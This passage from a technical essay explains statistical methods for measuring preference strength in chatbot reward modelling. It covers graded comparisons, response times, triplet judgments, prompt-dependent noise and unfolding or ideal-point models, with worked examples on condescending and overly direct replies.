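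They trained three language models on two sets of comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which people rated their preferences on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. The symmetric version had the best average in seven of twelve combinations of model, data set and benchmark, a useful but inconsistent improvement over the hand-picked rules.

How well the method predicts strength matters more for measuring distances. On 448 test comparisons from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to an already trained reward model gave at best 16.1% and 48.7%. But about 22% of the HelpSteer2 training comparisons are ties, so always answering "about equal" would be exactly right nearly as often as the new method.

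The symmetric version made 35% fewer errors than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on one benchmark, and its average score difference on the pairs it got wrong was 87% smaller. The penalty may explain part of the second result, since it shrinks the whole scale. A fairer comparison would divide each model's average difference on the pairs it got wrong by its typical difference on the pairs it ordered correctly.

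In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one level, and benchmark performance hardly changed because the thresholds moved to compensate. The method is therefore robust to raters who are uniformly too generous with "much", but this also means that the words don't stand for fixed amounts.

### When binary answers rank better

More detailed judgments can make a ranking worse. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) study a simple counting method that adds up each item's results, with "much more" counting for more than "slightly more". They prove that, with enough comparisons, the method makes fewer ranking errors when every answer is reduced to a win or loss.

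The proof relies on a model in which the gap between two items affects which one a rater picks, but not how strong the answer is once the rater has picked. Strength is then pure noise, so adding it up can only make the result worse. The model also excludes ties.

In the threshold model, strength does depend on the gap. Among raters who pick the more condescending reply, 45% say "much more" for A and B, and 74% for D and E. Whether graded answers order a pair more reliably than binary ones therefore depends on the model. Suppose "slightly" counts as 1 and "much" as 2. Under the threshold model, 100 graded answers order A and B about as reliably as 131 binary ones. If the same proportion of answers are "much" but their strength is unrelated to the gap, 100 graded answers are about as reliable as 87 binary ones.

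Xu and colleagues also tested the counting method on film ratings from the website MovieLens. They turned each user's ratings of two films into a comparison and used 70% of the comparisons to predict the rest. Counting wins and losses gave better predictions than summing rating differences. But some people spread their ratings more widely than others, and summing differences gives those people more weight. The result may therefore reflect different uses of the rating scale as much as noise in the strength of preferences.

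Evidence from HelpSteer3 suggests that the strength of annotators' preferences helps predict whether another annotator will agree. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, held out one annotator's judgment at a time and kept the cases where all the others agreed on the better response. When the others' average strength was at most 1.5 out of 3, the held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When it was higher, all 3,929 held-out judgments agreed. The test excludes pairs on which the other annotators disagreed, so it provides little evidence about the hardest cases.

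Before using the strengths, an analyst can similarly check whether "much more" makes up a larger share of the winning answers on lopsided pairs than on close ones. If it doesn't, the analyst can still discard the strengths. They would not affect a likelihood fit of Xu and colleagues' own model, because in that model they contain no information about the gaps. The argument against graded answers therefore applies mainly to adding them up.

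### What response times can reveal

People usually decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. Psychologists have found this both when people judge which of two numbers is larger and when they choose between favourite colours. Recording how long a rater takes to decide requires almost no extra effort. If a rater takes one second to pick E over A but six seconds to pick C over B, the first gap is probably larger.

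The economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer turned this idea into an identification argument in *Time will tell*. They first point out that, without any assumption about noise, the share of people who pick D over C doesn't show which has the higher average. Suppose 60 raters find D more condescending than C by one unit, and 40 find it less condescending by two units. Most raters pick D as more condescending, but on average D is 0.2 units less condescending.

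Response times can rule out such cases if stronger impressions always produce faster answers. At any moment, the raters who have answered are those whose impressions exceed some strength *v*. If D has at least as many votes as C at every moment, then for every *v*, at least as many raters favour D by more than *v* as favour C by more than *v*, so the average impression can't favour C. In the example, the 40 raters with stronger impressions would answer first, so C would take an early lead and the analyst could not conclude that D is more condescending.

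Response times can also rank gaps if the noise for each pair is symmetric. Suppose raters pick *x* over *y* with probability *p*, which is above one half, and the true gap is *d*. Impressions below zero favour *y*, so their share is 1 − *p*, and by symmetry the same share lies above 2*d*. The impressions above 2*d* make up (1 − *p*)/*p* of those that favour *x*, and they produce the fastest answers. The time by which that fraction of the raters who pick *x* have answered therefore depends only on *d*, and a shorter time means a larger gap.

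For B over A, where *p* is 69%, this is the time by which 45% of those who pick B have answered. For E over D, where *p* is 93%, it is the time by which 7% of those who pick E have answered. Comparing average times would be a mistake, because the average also depends on the amount of noise.

This method lets the noise differ from pair to pair, which choice frequencies alone don't allow, but the relation between strength and speed must be the same for every pair. If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, response times can predict choice rates for pairs that nobody compared. The published version of *Time will tell* (2021) reports remarkable accuracy with these tools.

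### Why speed is hard to use

Long replies take longer to read, and some raters are slower than others. Raters may also speed up with practice or slow down when tired, and a careless click is fast whatever the gap. Replies A and B might also get fast answers despite their small gap, because they differ by only one remark.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to limit these problems by comparing response times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. In each group, their method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial entry with a difference of zero at the bottom. It then finds scale values whose differences make these rankings probable. The model also learns which item the rater picked, because a difference with the wrong sign would fall below the zero entry.

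The method uses the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top, choosing each entry with probability proportional to e raised to its value. Suppose a rater picks E over D quickly and B over A slowly. With the assumed gaps of 1.5 and 0.5, the observed ranking has a probability of 39%. Swapping the gaps would lower this to 19%. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

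With simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83% as much data. It kept an advantage when the times were simulated from a different theory of decision-making, although noisier times reduced it.

Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, which contains 227 crowdworkers' preferences between chatbot responses, with four judgments per comparison. The model trained on response times performed poorly even after they grouped answers by annotator and text length. The workers had also rated strength, filled in separate categories and written justifications, which may have hidden any relation between speed and strength of preference. Stated strength raised the score on an outside benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.414).

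Agreement among the four annotators worked best, with a gain of 3 points. This is essentially a choice frequency, the kind of evidence Thurstone used. This result suggests that a fixed budget is better spent on a few more judgments of each pair than on elaborate use of timing data. A study that uses response times should ask one question per screen, start timing only when both replies are visible, and check that real times work better than randomly shuffled ones.

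### Triplets and comparisons of differences

Raters can also judge distances directly by answering triplet questions, such as whether D is closer in condescension to A or to E. Enough of these answers can determine the spacing, but raters must read three replies for each question instead of two.

To fit a scale, a computer starts with arbitrary positions and moves the items to reduce a loss. One common loss for each answer is

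log(1 + e^(1 + *near* − *far*)),

where *near* is the distance to the item that the rater called closer and *far* is the distance to the other. If a rater says that D is closer to E than to A, the loss is 0.97 with the assumed values. With the squared values, rescaled to the same range, it is 2.32 because they put D closer to A. Raters' mistakes add to the loss but don't stop the fit. With few items, the answers leave some slack, and the loss itself decides where the items settle within it.

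This loss also works when items have positions in several dimensions. *LORE* (Anand, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty so that fitting the model also determines the number of dimensions. The penalty is the sum of the square roots of the singular values, which measure how widely the items spread along each axis. It is larger for narrow axes relative to their width, so an axis that explains few answers shrinks to zero.

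On judgments of which foods taste similar, LORE correctly predicted 82.5% of unseen answers with about three dimensions. Older methods predicted 81.7 to 82.8% but used all 15 available dimensions. The first LORE axis ran from sweet to savoury foods. On a set of car images, LORE also found about three dimensions but predicted only 52% of answers, barely better than guessing. A small number of dimensions therefore means little unless the predictions are good. Anand and colleagues also have no guarantee that LORE finds the true number of dimensions.

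A designer can test a concept such as condescension by checking how many dimensions are needed to predict raters' answers. If raters attend only to condescension, one dimension should predict their answers about as well as several. If a second dimension clearly helps, raters may be mixing in another property, such as length. The question should name the property, because asking about similarity in general could produce axes that don't include condescension.

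Raters do not need to answer every triplet. Theory suggests that a well-chosen sample on the order of *Nd* log *N* triplets can be enough, where *N* is the number of items and *d* here is the number of dimensions. For 50 items and one dimension, that is about 200 triplets, times an unknown constant. In a simulation with 50 foods, Anand and colleagues used 5% of the triplets, or about 2,900.

Raters can also say which of two gaps is larger, such as the gap between replies A and B or that between D and E. The two gaps don't have to share a reply, so this question can compare distant parts of the scale, but raters may have to read four replies and keep two differences in mind. It is best for checking a few gaps that matter to the designer.

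### Noise that differs between prompts

Replies to one user's question may be harder to tell apart than replies to another's, perhaps because the question was vague. Khorasani and colleagues describe this by dividing each gap by a noise scale *q* that depends on the prompt:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*))/*q*)).

Doubling *q* and all the scale values for that prompt leaves every probability unchanged. A rate of 84% could come from a small gap with little noise or from a gap twice as large with twice the noise. Choice rates alone therefore can't show whether two replies to one prompt are further apart than two replies to another.

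A margin, which is a known amount in the units of the scale, can separate the gap from the noise. Khorasani and colleagues subtract a margin *m* from the gap and divide the result by the noise *q*, which gives *t* = (gap − *m*)/*q*. They prove that exact values of *t* determine *q* only if the comparisons contain a cycle around which the margins don't cancel.

Replies C, D and E form such a cycle. Suppose *q* is 2 and every margin is 1. The gaps from C to D, D to E and C to E are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, so the values of *t* are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The two shorter gaps must add up to the longest, so adding their values of *t* and subtracting the last one eliminates the gaps:

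0 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −(1 + 1 − 1)/*q*.

This gives *q* = 2, and the gaps can then be calculated. If the margin for C and E were 2, the margins would add up as the gaps do, and the values of *t* would be 0, 0.25 and 0.25. These values would fit both a *q* of 2 with the true gaps and a *q* of 1 with gaps of 1, 1.25 and 2.25.

Graded answers can also form a cycle by comparing the same pair at two different margins. The *z* values for "more at all" and "much more" differ by *τ*/*q*. Suppose they are 0.5 and −0.5 for two replies to one prompt, but 0.5 and 0 for two replies to another. If "much more" means the same amount in both cases, the second prompt has twice the noise, and its gap is twice as large. But raters may instead have lowered their threshold for "much more" on the second prompt, which would make the two gaps equal. Khorasani and colleagues note that thresholds free to vary between prompts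 can absorb changes in noise.

Existing data rarely contain the necessary cycles, because most prompts have only one pair of responses. Khorasani and colleagues found that none of 6,765 HelpSteer2 prompts and only 12 of 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts met their condition, excluding responses compared with themselves. They therefore trained one network to predict the noise scale from the prompt, without claiming that it recovers the true noise. A chatbot trained with the predicted scale won 65% of 800 contests against a standard baseline, as judged by a separate reward model, compared with 57% when the scale was constant.

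### Choosing what to collect

The best choice depends on what the designer will do with the scale.

| Intended use | What to collect | Main cost | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking replies | Binary comparisons | Two replies to read per judgment | Raters share one order |
| Applying a cut-off | Binary comparisons with a reply at the cut-off | Repeated judgments of replies near the cut-off | The chosen reply marks the right point |
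| Predicting how many people will notice a difference | Repeated binary comparisons | Many judgments per pair | One curve holds for pairs that nobody compared |
| Weighing condescension against another concept | Graded comparisons, with triplets for a subset | One more detail per answer, and a third reply to read in each triplet | "Much more" marks a constant amount, and distances add up |
| Comparing gaps across prompts | Direct questions about which gap is larger | Up to four replies to read per judgment | Raters judge differences the same way for every prompt |
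| Checking whether raters use one property or several | Triplets | Hundreds or thousands of questions | Closeness in the fitted space matches raters' sense of similarity |

For a trade-off between concepts, graded comparisons are usually the best place to start. They add information about gaps with little extra effort, and the analyst can still reduce them to binary answers. A few hundred triplets can then test the fitted spacing. If most raters place D closer to A but the fitted scale places it closer to E, those gaps are not a reliable basis for a trade-off. Response times are worth recording when the software does it automatically, but the evidence so far is too weak to base a scale on them.

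## Concepts with a best amount: unfolding models

Every scale so far runs from less to more of a concept, such as condescension, and raters agree about which end is which. Directness also runs from less to more, but it has a best amount, and a designer may want to know how close each reply comes to it. How to build that scale depends on whether people agree on the best amount.

In this section, A to D are four answers to the user with the failing business plan, not the spreadsheet replies. A is the evasive answer, B is a new one that only hints that cash might get tight, C is the plain answer and D is the harsh one. Suppose their directness is 0, 1, 3 and 7.

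### One peak for everyone

If everyone agrees that the best amount of directness is 3, suitable directness is itself a graded concept. Raters can judge which of two answers is closer to that level, and an unchanged Bradley-Terry model with one value per answer can use their judgments.

A problem arises only if the analyst predicts the value from directness with a curve that only rises or only falls. Suppose the true suitability of an answer with directness *x* is −(*x* − 3)²/4, so that raters pick C over A 90% of the time and C over D 98% of the time. If the analyst has equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the best-fitting straight line falls by 0.2 for each unit of directness. It ranks the evasive answer A highest and predicts that raters will pick C over A only 35% of the time. Adding a squared term removes the error, and a neural network can learn the bend without being given one.

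Asking raters two questions is still worthwhile. "Which answer is more direct?" gives the positions of the answers, and "Which comes closer to the right level?" gives the curve over those positions. A designer can't tell from responses to the second question alone whether a poor answer is too harsh or too evasive.

Suppose a robot holds out a cup to a person, who finds it uncomfortable at close range and can't reach it from far away. A feature trace that starts close and moves outwards passes the best distance on the way. If the trace has 31 states and the 11th is the best, the 55 pairs among the first 11 states are in the wrong order, and the 210 pairs from the 11th state onwards are in the right order. The other 200 pairs each compare a state that is too close with one that is too far, and the movement doesn't show which is worse. The person should therefore split the trace at the peak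 and give two traces that both start there. If the two ends are not equally bad, the person can label them with percentages, as for any trace that stops above the minimum.

### Two camps

Now suppose that half the raters want answers as gentle as possible and half want them as blunt as possible. The two halves disagree about every pair, so every choice rate is 50% and a Bradley-Terry fit gives all four answers the same value. Raters who chose at random would produce the same rates, so a designer could wrongly conclude that directness doesn't matter to users, when every rater here cares about it.

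If the camps make up 60% and 40% of raters, the pooled scale ranks the answers as the larger camp does and treats the smaller camp's preferences as noise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning for collective decisions, notes that Bradley-Terry averaging hides such differences. One alternative it covers gives each output a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution would show that people disagree about D, but not what D's critics want instead. To show that, the model needs to represent each person's best amount.

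### Unfolding, step by step

In Coombs's unfolding model, items and people have positions on the same line. A person's position is their ideal point, and they rank items by closeness to it. Someone with an ideal point of 2.5 is 0.5 away from C, 1.5 from B, 2.5 from A and 4.5 from D, so they rank the answers C, B, A, D from best to worst.

In *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements*, Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2004) explain that as the ideal point moves along the line, the ranking changes only when the point passes the midpoint between two items, which then swap places. Four items have six midpoints, so only 7 of the 24 possible rankings can occur.

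| Ideal point | Ranking, best first | Answers that swap at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | ABCD | A and B |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | BACD | A and C |
| 1.5 to 2 | BCAD | B and C |
| 2 to 3.5 | CBAD | A and D |
| 3.5 to 4 | CBDA | B and D |
| 4 to 5 | CDBA | C and D |
| Above 5 | DCBA | None |

Folding the line at a person's ideal point puts the items on both sides into a single order by distance from that point, which is the person's ranking. The models are called unfolding models because the analyst sees only these folded rankings and has to recover the line from them.

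The analyst first finds the only two rankings that are exact reverses of each other, ABCD and DCBA. They give the order of the answers along the line, but not which end is the direct one. The analyst then arranges the other rankings between these two so that each differs from the next by one swap. The order of the swaps gives the order of the midpoints.

That order contains information about distances. Someone who ranks the answers CBAD prefers C to B, so their ideal point is above the midpoint of B and C. They also prefer A to D, so it is below the midpoint of A and D. Hence

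(*B* + *C*)/2 < (*A* + *D*)/2, and therefore *B* − *A* < *D* − *C*,

where the letters now stand for positions. The gap between A and B must be smaller than the gap between C and D, as it is here (1 against 4). If it were larger, the midpoint of A and D would come first and the middle ranking would be BCDA instead of CBAD. Both rankings are compatible with the order of the answers, which by itself allows eight rankings, but no single set of positions allows both.

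When raters judge which answer is more direct, they all give the same order, whatever the gaps between the answers. Differences in taste can reveal some of those gaps, but only if the tastes are varied enough. The two camps produce only the rankings ABCD and DCBA, which reveal the order of the answers but not the gaps between them.

Even with all seven rankings, we can tell little about the size of the gaps. Positions of 0, 1, 2 and 3.1 would produce the same seven, and so would 0, 1, 100 and 102. More items give more midpoints and therefore more comparisons between gaps.

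The inference also assumes that people mind an excess as much as an equal shortfall. If they mind it *k* times as much, the same reasoning shows only that the gap from A to B is smaller than *k* times the gap from C to D. For harsh answers, *k* could easily be well above 1.

### What pooled choices measure

An analyst may know what share of people prefer each answer but not who chose what. In *The Relationship Between the Thurstonian Law of Comparative Judgment and Other Models*, Manichev, Fedorov and Bykov (2018) explain what these shares mean under Coombs's model. In that model, a person prefers the lower of two items if their ideal point is below the items' midpoint, so the share who prefer it depends on the midpoint and on how ideal points are distributed. Thurstone's law relates the same share to the distance between the items.

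Suppose ideal points are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. If the midpoint between B and C is 2 and the midpoint between A and D is 3.5, then 31% of people prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to D. As long as some people have ideal points between any two midpoints, a higher midpoint means that a larger share of people prefer the lower option, so these two percentages alone show that the gap from A to B is smaller than the gap from C to D. To estimate the sizes of the gaps as well, the psychologist Bechtel assumed that ideal points are normally distributed and calculated each midpoint from the share. Sixtl later estimated the distribution from the data.

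Thurstone's law would misrepresent these choices. In this population, 69% prefer C to B, 89% prefer B to A and 77% prefer C to A. C is above B on the pooled scale, so more people should prefer C to A than prefer B to A. Fewer do, and no increasing link function can fit that pattern.

Kamiya and colleagues point out that, when an odd number of people follow the unfolding model, pooling their judgments by majority vote on each pair gives the ranking of the person with the median ideal point. In the example, that ranking is CBAD. It is a reasonable guide if the chatbot has to send everyone the same answer, but it isn't a scale of directness.

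### Ideal points with noise

Real people make mistakes, so most current models turn closeness into a probability. If *a* is a person's ideal point and *F* is the link function, the probability that this person prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *F*((*y* − *a*)² − (*x* − *a*)²).

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to learn the preferences of chatbot users. The difference of squares equals 2(*y* − *x*)(*m* − *a*), where *m* is the midpoint of the two items. Someone whose ideal point is at the midpoint chooses at random. Choices become more consistent as the items move further apart and as the ideal point moves away from the midpoint.

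Squaring the distances is a modelling choice that affects the predicted rates. For a person at 3, the difference in squared distance is 4 for C over B and 7 for A over D, so choosing A over D should be easier. With plain distances, the differences are 2 and 1, so choosing C over B should be easier. Both versions predict the ranking CBAD. As with the link function in a Bradley-Terry fit, some of the spacing that an ideal-point model recovers comes from the formula.

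If the items' positions are already known, ordinary logistic regression can estimate a person's ideal point. Apart from a constant, the person's liking for an item is proportional to 2*ax* − *x*², so the analyst predicts choices from *x* and *x*². If the fitted curve is *b*₁*x* − *b*₂*x*² with *b*₂ positive, the ideal point is *b*₁/(2*b*₂).

Each noise-free choice shows on which side of a midpoint the ideal point lies, and many choices are redundant. Someone who prefers C to B must also prefer C to A. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) studies how many comparisons it takes to locate a person's ideal point among items whose positions are known. With randomly placed items, the number is roughly proportional to the number of attributes divided by the acceptable error. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers reduces this number substantially. The items also need a suitable spread.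 If they are close together, the midpoints are too, and if they are very far apart, most midpoints lie where nobody's ideal point could be.

### Disagreeing from below and from above

Raters can also judge one answer at a time, for instance by agreeing or disagreeing that "this answer is about as direct as I would like". A rater may disagree because the answer is too blunt or too vague. In unfolding models, a rater who wants less directness than the answer has "disagrees from below", and one who wants more "disagrees from above".

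The generalized graded unfolding model, which James Roberts and colleagues developed, builds this in. Each visible answer combines two hidden ones. Let *t* be the person's ideal point minus the item's position. In the simplest version, with two answer categories, the hidden responses have these weights:

- disagree from below: 1
- agree from below: e^(*t* − *τ*)
- agree from above: e^(2*t* − *τ*)
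- disagree from above: e^(3*t*)

The probability of each response is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights. The threshold *τ* is normally negative, and −*τ* is roughly the distance at which people become as likely to disagree as to agree. With *τ* = −2, someone whose ideal point matches the answer agrees 88% of the time. This falls to 53% at a distance of 2 in either direction and 12% at a distance of 4. Someone who wants an answer 2 units more direct disagrees 47% of the time, nearly always from above. The full model adds a parameter for how sharply agreement falls with distance and allows more than two response categories, each with a version from below and one from above. *Fitting item response unfolding models to Likert-scale data using mirt in R* shows how to fit such models with free software.

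A monotone model treats "disagree" as always meaning less, so it groups people who find C too blunt with people who find it too vague. This error can make one dimension look like two. Tay and Ng (2018), in *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs*, describe a proof that principal components analysis, a standard way to count the dimensions in a set of ratings, finds two components when the ratings come from ideal points on a single line. They suggest that this may have prolonged the dispute over whether happiness and sadness are opposites or separate dimensions. People near the middle of the line agree both that they are slightly happy and that they are slightly unhappy, which makes happiness and sadness look less opposed than they are.

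A designer who can still choose the question has a simpler option, which is to ask people whether an item is above or below their ideal. Manichev and colleagues describe this approach, which comes from the psychometrician David Andrich. For directness, the question would be whether an answer is too direct or not direct enough. The probability of "too direct" rises steadily with directness, so a monotone model applies even though people have different ideal points.

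Under the logistic curve, the ideal points cancel out. Among people who call exactly one of B and C too direct, the odds of naming C are e^(*C* − *B*), whatever their ideal points are. If B is at 1 and C is at 3, the odds are 7.4 to 1, so about 88 in 100 of these people would name C. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, and it measures directness rather than popularity.

### Several attributes

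People may care about an answer's length as well as its directness. Items and ideal points then have positions in a space with several dimensions, and people prefer items closer to their ideal point.

Each added dimension makes the model harder to refute. Kamiya and colleagues note that when the number of dimensions is at least one less than the number of items, every ranking can occur. With four items and three dimensions, all 24 rankings are possible, so no ranking could count against the model. The items should therefore far outnumber the dimensions.

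The analyst also needs a way to measure distance, because directness may matter more than length. The two may interact too, as when someone likes bluntness in a short answer but not in a long one. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, learn the distance measure and a person's ideal point together. For an item *x* and an ideal point *u*, both lists of attribute values, the squared distance is

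(*x* − *u*)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *u*),

where the matrix *M* holds a weight for each attribute and each interaction. The ideal point is identified only if *M* is positive definite, which means that every attribute and every combination of attributes affects the distance. If length has no effect on someone's choices, the choices can't reveal that person's ideal length, but then the designer doesn't need it. *M* itself is identified only up to its unit when choices are free of noise.

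One person rarely answers enough questions to determine the whole matrix *M* that defines distance. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) assumes that people share *M* and differ only in their ideal points. With *d* attributes, *M* contains *d*(*d* + 1)/2 unknowns and each ideal point contains *d*. For ten attributes, one person would have to supply at least 65 measurements. If 55 people share *M*, 11 measurements each can be enough, provided there are at least 66 items. These minimums assume that each measurement gives exactly how much closer one item is than another to the person's ideal point. Real choices show only which item is closer, and are sometimes wrong, so more of them are needed.

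Having enough measurements does not guarantee that the weights and ideal points can be recovered. In one of Canal and colleagues' counterexamples, each item has exactly one attribute, and each person wants the same amount of every attribute. All items are then equally far from a given person, so comparing them gives no information about the weights or ideal points.

Both methods start from known attribute values. When the positions of the items are unknown as well, the model can recover the arrangement only up to a shift, a rotation and a reflection, and sometimes not even that. Chen, Ying and Zhang (2020), in *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization*, give an example with two items and three people. The first person is 1 unit from one item and 3 from the other, the second is 2 from both, and the third is 3 and 1 away. If the items are 4 apart, all three people are on the line between them. But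 the items could also be 3 apart, with the people off to the side. The data contain only distances between people and items, so both arrangements fit. This ambiguity disappears if all the points must lie on a single line, because then only a gap of 4 fits.

Chen, Ying and Zhang prove that the true arrangement can be recovered as the numbers of people and items grow, if both are varied enough. They applied the method to United States Senate votes from 2003 and 2004, where most of the points fell near a single line from liberal to conservative. When they applied it to 943 people's choices of films, one dimension matched the film's popularity and the other its release date. An analyst looking for a particular concept in such a space may instead find something else that explains the choices better.

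### Ideal points for language models

Reward models for chatbots usually assume one scale for everyone. A neural reward model can represent a peak that everyone shares, because its score can rise and then fall as the amount increases, but it cannot represent two groups with different peaks. *PAL* is designed for groups that differ in this way.

A shared network turns each prompt and response into a point in a learned space. Each user's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Two prototypes would be enough for the two camps. Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and the weights so that the preferred response is closer to the user's ideal point than the other response, as measured by squared distance. For a new user, training adjusts only the weights, which requires few comparisons. In a second version, the ideal point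 depends on the prompt, so the model can represent a user who wants bluntness about a business plan and tact about a bereavement.

Chen, Rege and colleagues report that small networks trained this way on top of existing models predicted preferences about as well as strong reward models. They tested summaries, generated images, and an artificial data set that mixes the preferences of different personas. They also criticize current data sets for hiding differences between people, because the developers gave raters rigid instructions about what to prefer. Good results on such data show that the method is efficient, but they are weak evidence that real users have different ideal points, since the instructions may have removed most of the differences.

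The learned space also has no named axes. It may predict that one user will prefer C and another D without showing that directness is the reason. A designer who wants a scale of directness still has to ask people to judge directness.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares this approach to models that political scientists have long used for voters. It also asks what it means to align a system with "the people" when people want different things, a question that no model of preferences settles. Separate ideal points let a chatbot treat users differently, but when it must treat them all alike, as in a public announcement, somebody has to decide how to weigh the groups' different preferences.

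### Ideal-point or monotone?

The longest argument over when ideal-point models are worth the effort concerns personality questionnaires, in which people agree or disagree with statements about themselves. Most questionnaires assume a monotone model, which psychologists call a dominance model, in which more organized people are more likely to agree with "I am organized". Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *75 years After Likert*, argued that people instead agree with statements close to their own position, and reviewed research in which ideal-point methods did better.

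*Item Responding in Personality Assessment* (Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues) compared two ideal-point models with two monotone models on a widely used questionnaire. The ideal-point models fitted as well or better because they can produce a rising curve but don't have to. This is an advantage in practice, but it makes a good fit weaker evidence for the model. If a statement's peak lies beyond nearly everyone who answers, an ideal-point model behaves like a monotone one, so a slightly better fit may reflect only its greater freedom. *Constructing Personality scales under the Assumptions of an Ideal Point Response Process* (Chernyshenko, Stark and colleagues, 2007) found that the ideal-point approach gave test developers more flexibility without making the scores less valid.

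Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, in *Issues not to be overlooked in the dominance versus ideal point controversy*, replied that the right model depends on the concept and the statements. Only statements in the middle of the range can distinguish the models, and those are hard to write. One of their examples is a statement about owning a daily organizer but struggling to keep it current, which someone without an organizer can't sensibly answer. The answer to "My room neatness is about average" depends on whose rooms the person has in mind. They also warned that ideal-point models are harder to estimate accurately, and that reversing the scoring changes how well they fit, which doesn't happen with monotone models.

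The most serious objection to unfolding models is that two monotone attributes can look like one attribute with a peak. People might agree with "I enjoy chatting quietly with a friend at a café" because they are moderately outgoing, or because they are both warm and introverted. Both explanations may fit the ratings equally well.

The problem is worse for paired choices. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite a result by Tsai and Böckenholt that such choices can't distinguish the two kinds of model. With squared distances, this is because the difference 2(*y* − *x*)(*m* − *a*) is linear in the ideal point *a*, so a monotone model that gives each item an overall quality of −*x*² and a slope of 2*x* predicts exactly the same choices.

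The reverse does not hold, because the monotone model can produce choices that a one-dimensional unfolding model cannot. In the monotone model, an answer of middling directness can be so poor that some people rank it last. In the unfolding model, the item ranked last is always at one end of the scale. If separate comparisons have already established how direct each answer is, the test is stricter, because preferences between two answers must then change at the midpoint between them.

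Tay and Ng review studies that looked for attributes that people can have too much of. Earlier studies of conscientiousness and job performance all used monotone scoring, and just under half found that performance rises and then falls at high levels of conscientiousness. When another team scored its own data both ways, ideal-point scoring found the curve in every case, while monotone scoring found it in 37.5% of cases in one set of results and 75% in another. But in simulations where people answered monotonically and no curve existed, ideal-point scoring still produced significant curves. Later simulations suggest that this problem fades with samples of around 2,000 people. Other studies found no practical difference between the methods.

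Outside personality testing, Massimino and Davenport cite evidence that ideal points predict people's choices better than the factor models common in recommendation systems, in which more of an attribute is always better or always worse. Recent work on questionnaires has moved towards choosing the model by topic. *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items*, published in 2025, recommends ideal-point models for social and political attitudes, where moderate statements are meaningful, and treats monotone models as simpler and generally good enough for personality. Both processes can also occur in the same answer. *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes* analyses 1,505 people's ratings of how appealing they found 15 sexual practices. Its model uses an ideal-point process for whether people found a practice appealing at all, and a monotone process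 for how readily they chose the extreme categories.

Tay and Ng expect ideal-point answers when people try to describe themselves accurately, when the attribute runs between two opposites, and when the items cover the middle. When much depends on the result, as in a job application, people may treat the statements as a test to pass and answer more monotonically. By these criteria, a monotone model suits judgments of which reply is more condescending, while an ideal-point model suits judgments of how direct people would like a reply to be. The ideal-point model will be worth the extra effort mainly when people disagree about how much directness is best.

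### Checking for a peak

The first check is to plot how often each rater chose an answer against how direct the answer is, with directness measured by a question about directness. A peak shows up as a rise followed by a fall. The plot should show raters separately or in groups with similar tastes, because pooling two groups with different tastes gives a flat curve. There must also be answers on both sides of the supposed peak. If the fitted peak lies beyond the most direct answer, the data support a curve that rises and levels off, but not a later fall.

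A bend can still come from a second attribute. If the most direct answers are also the shortest, raters may be objecting to the length. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares always fit models with more than one dimension for this reason. Writing new answers that are direct and long, or evasive and short, would test this better than any comparison of model fit.

A second check is to count how many rankings fall outside the permitted set, looking especially for people who put an answer from the middle of the range last. Four items are too few for this, because 29% of random rankings would pass. With five items, 11 of 120 rankings are permitted (9%), and with six, 16 of 720 (2%). These percentages assume that the analyst fixed the positions beforehand. An analyst who searches for the positions that fit best will find more agreement by chance, and should test them on rankings from other people. A single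 attribute can rarely explain every ranking, as Kamiya and colleagues note, so Van Blokland-Vogelesang's method allows for errors and looks for the line that comes closest to the observed rankings.

The third check is to see where a monotone fit goes wrong. Random errors scatter over the whole range, but a missed peak produces errors of the same sign at an extreme. The straight line fitted to suitable directness predicted that C would lose to A in most comparisons, but C won 90% of them. A straight line could have fitted perfectly if the data had included only A and D, so the check works only if raters have also judged answers from the middle.

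## Raters who disagree or use scales differently

Raters can disagree even about a concept such as condescension, which has no best amount. Of the five spreadsheet replies, reply D congratulates the user on trying, and one rater might call it "very condescending" while another calls it "slightly condescending". They may disagree about D, or they may see it the same way but use the word "very" differently. An analyst can correct for differences in how raters use words, but averaging the ratings would hide a real disagreement about D.

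### Which problems comparisons remove

Suppose Ana scores the replies 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 for condescension on a scale from 0 to 10. These scores match the assumed values except for where zero falls and how large a unit is. The table shows what Ben's scores might be if he differed from Ana in one way at a time.

| How Ben differs | Ben's scores for A to E | Pairs he orders differently from Ana |
|---|---|---|
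| Severity: he gives high scores more easily | 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Compression: he keeps his scores close together | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 of 10 |
| Drift: he scores B last, when he is adding 2 points to everything | 1, 4, 3, 5, 8 | 1 of 10 |
| Carelessness: he enters 0 for D by mistake | 1, 2, 3, 0, 8 | 3 of 10 |
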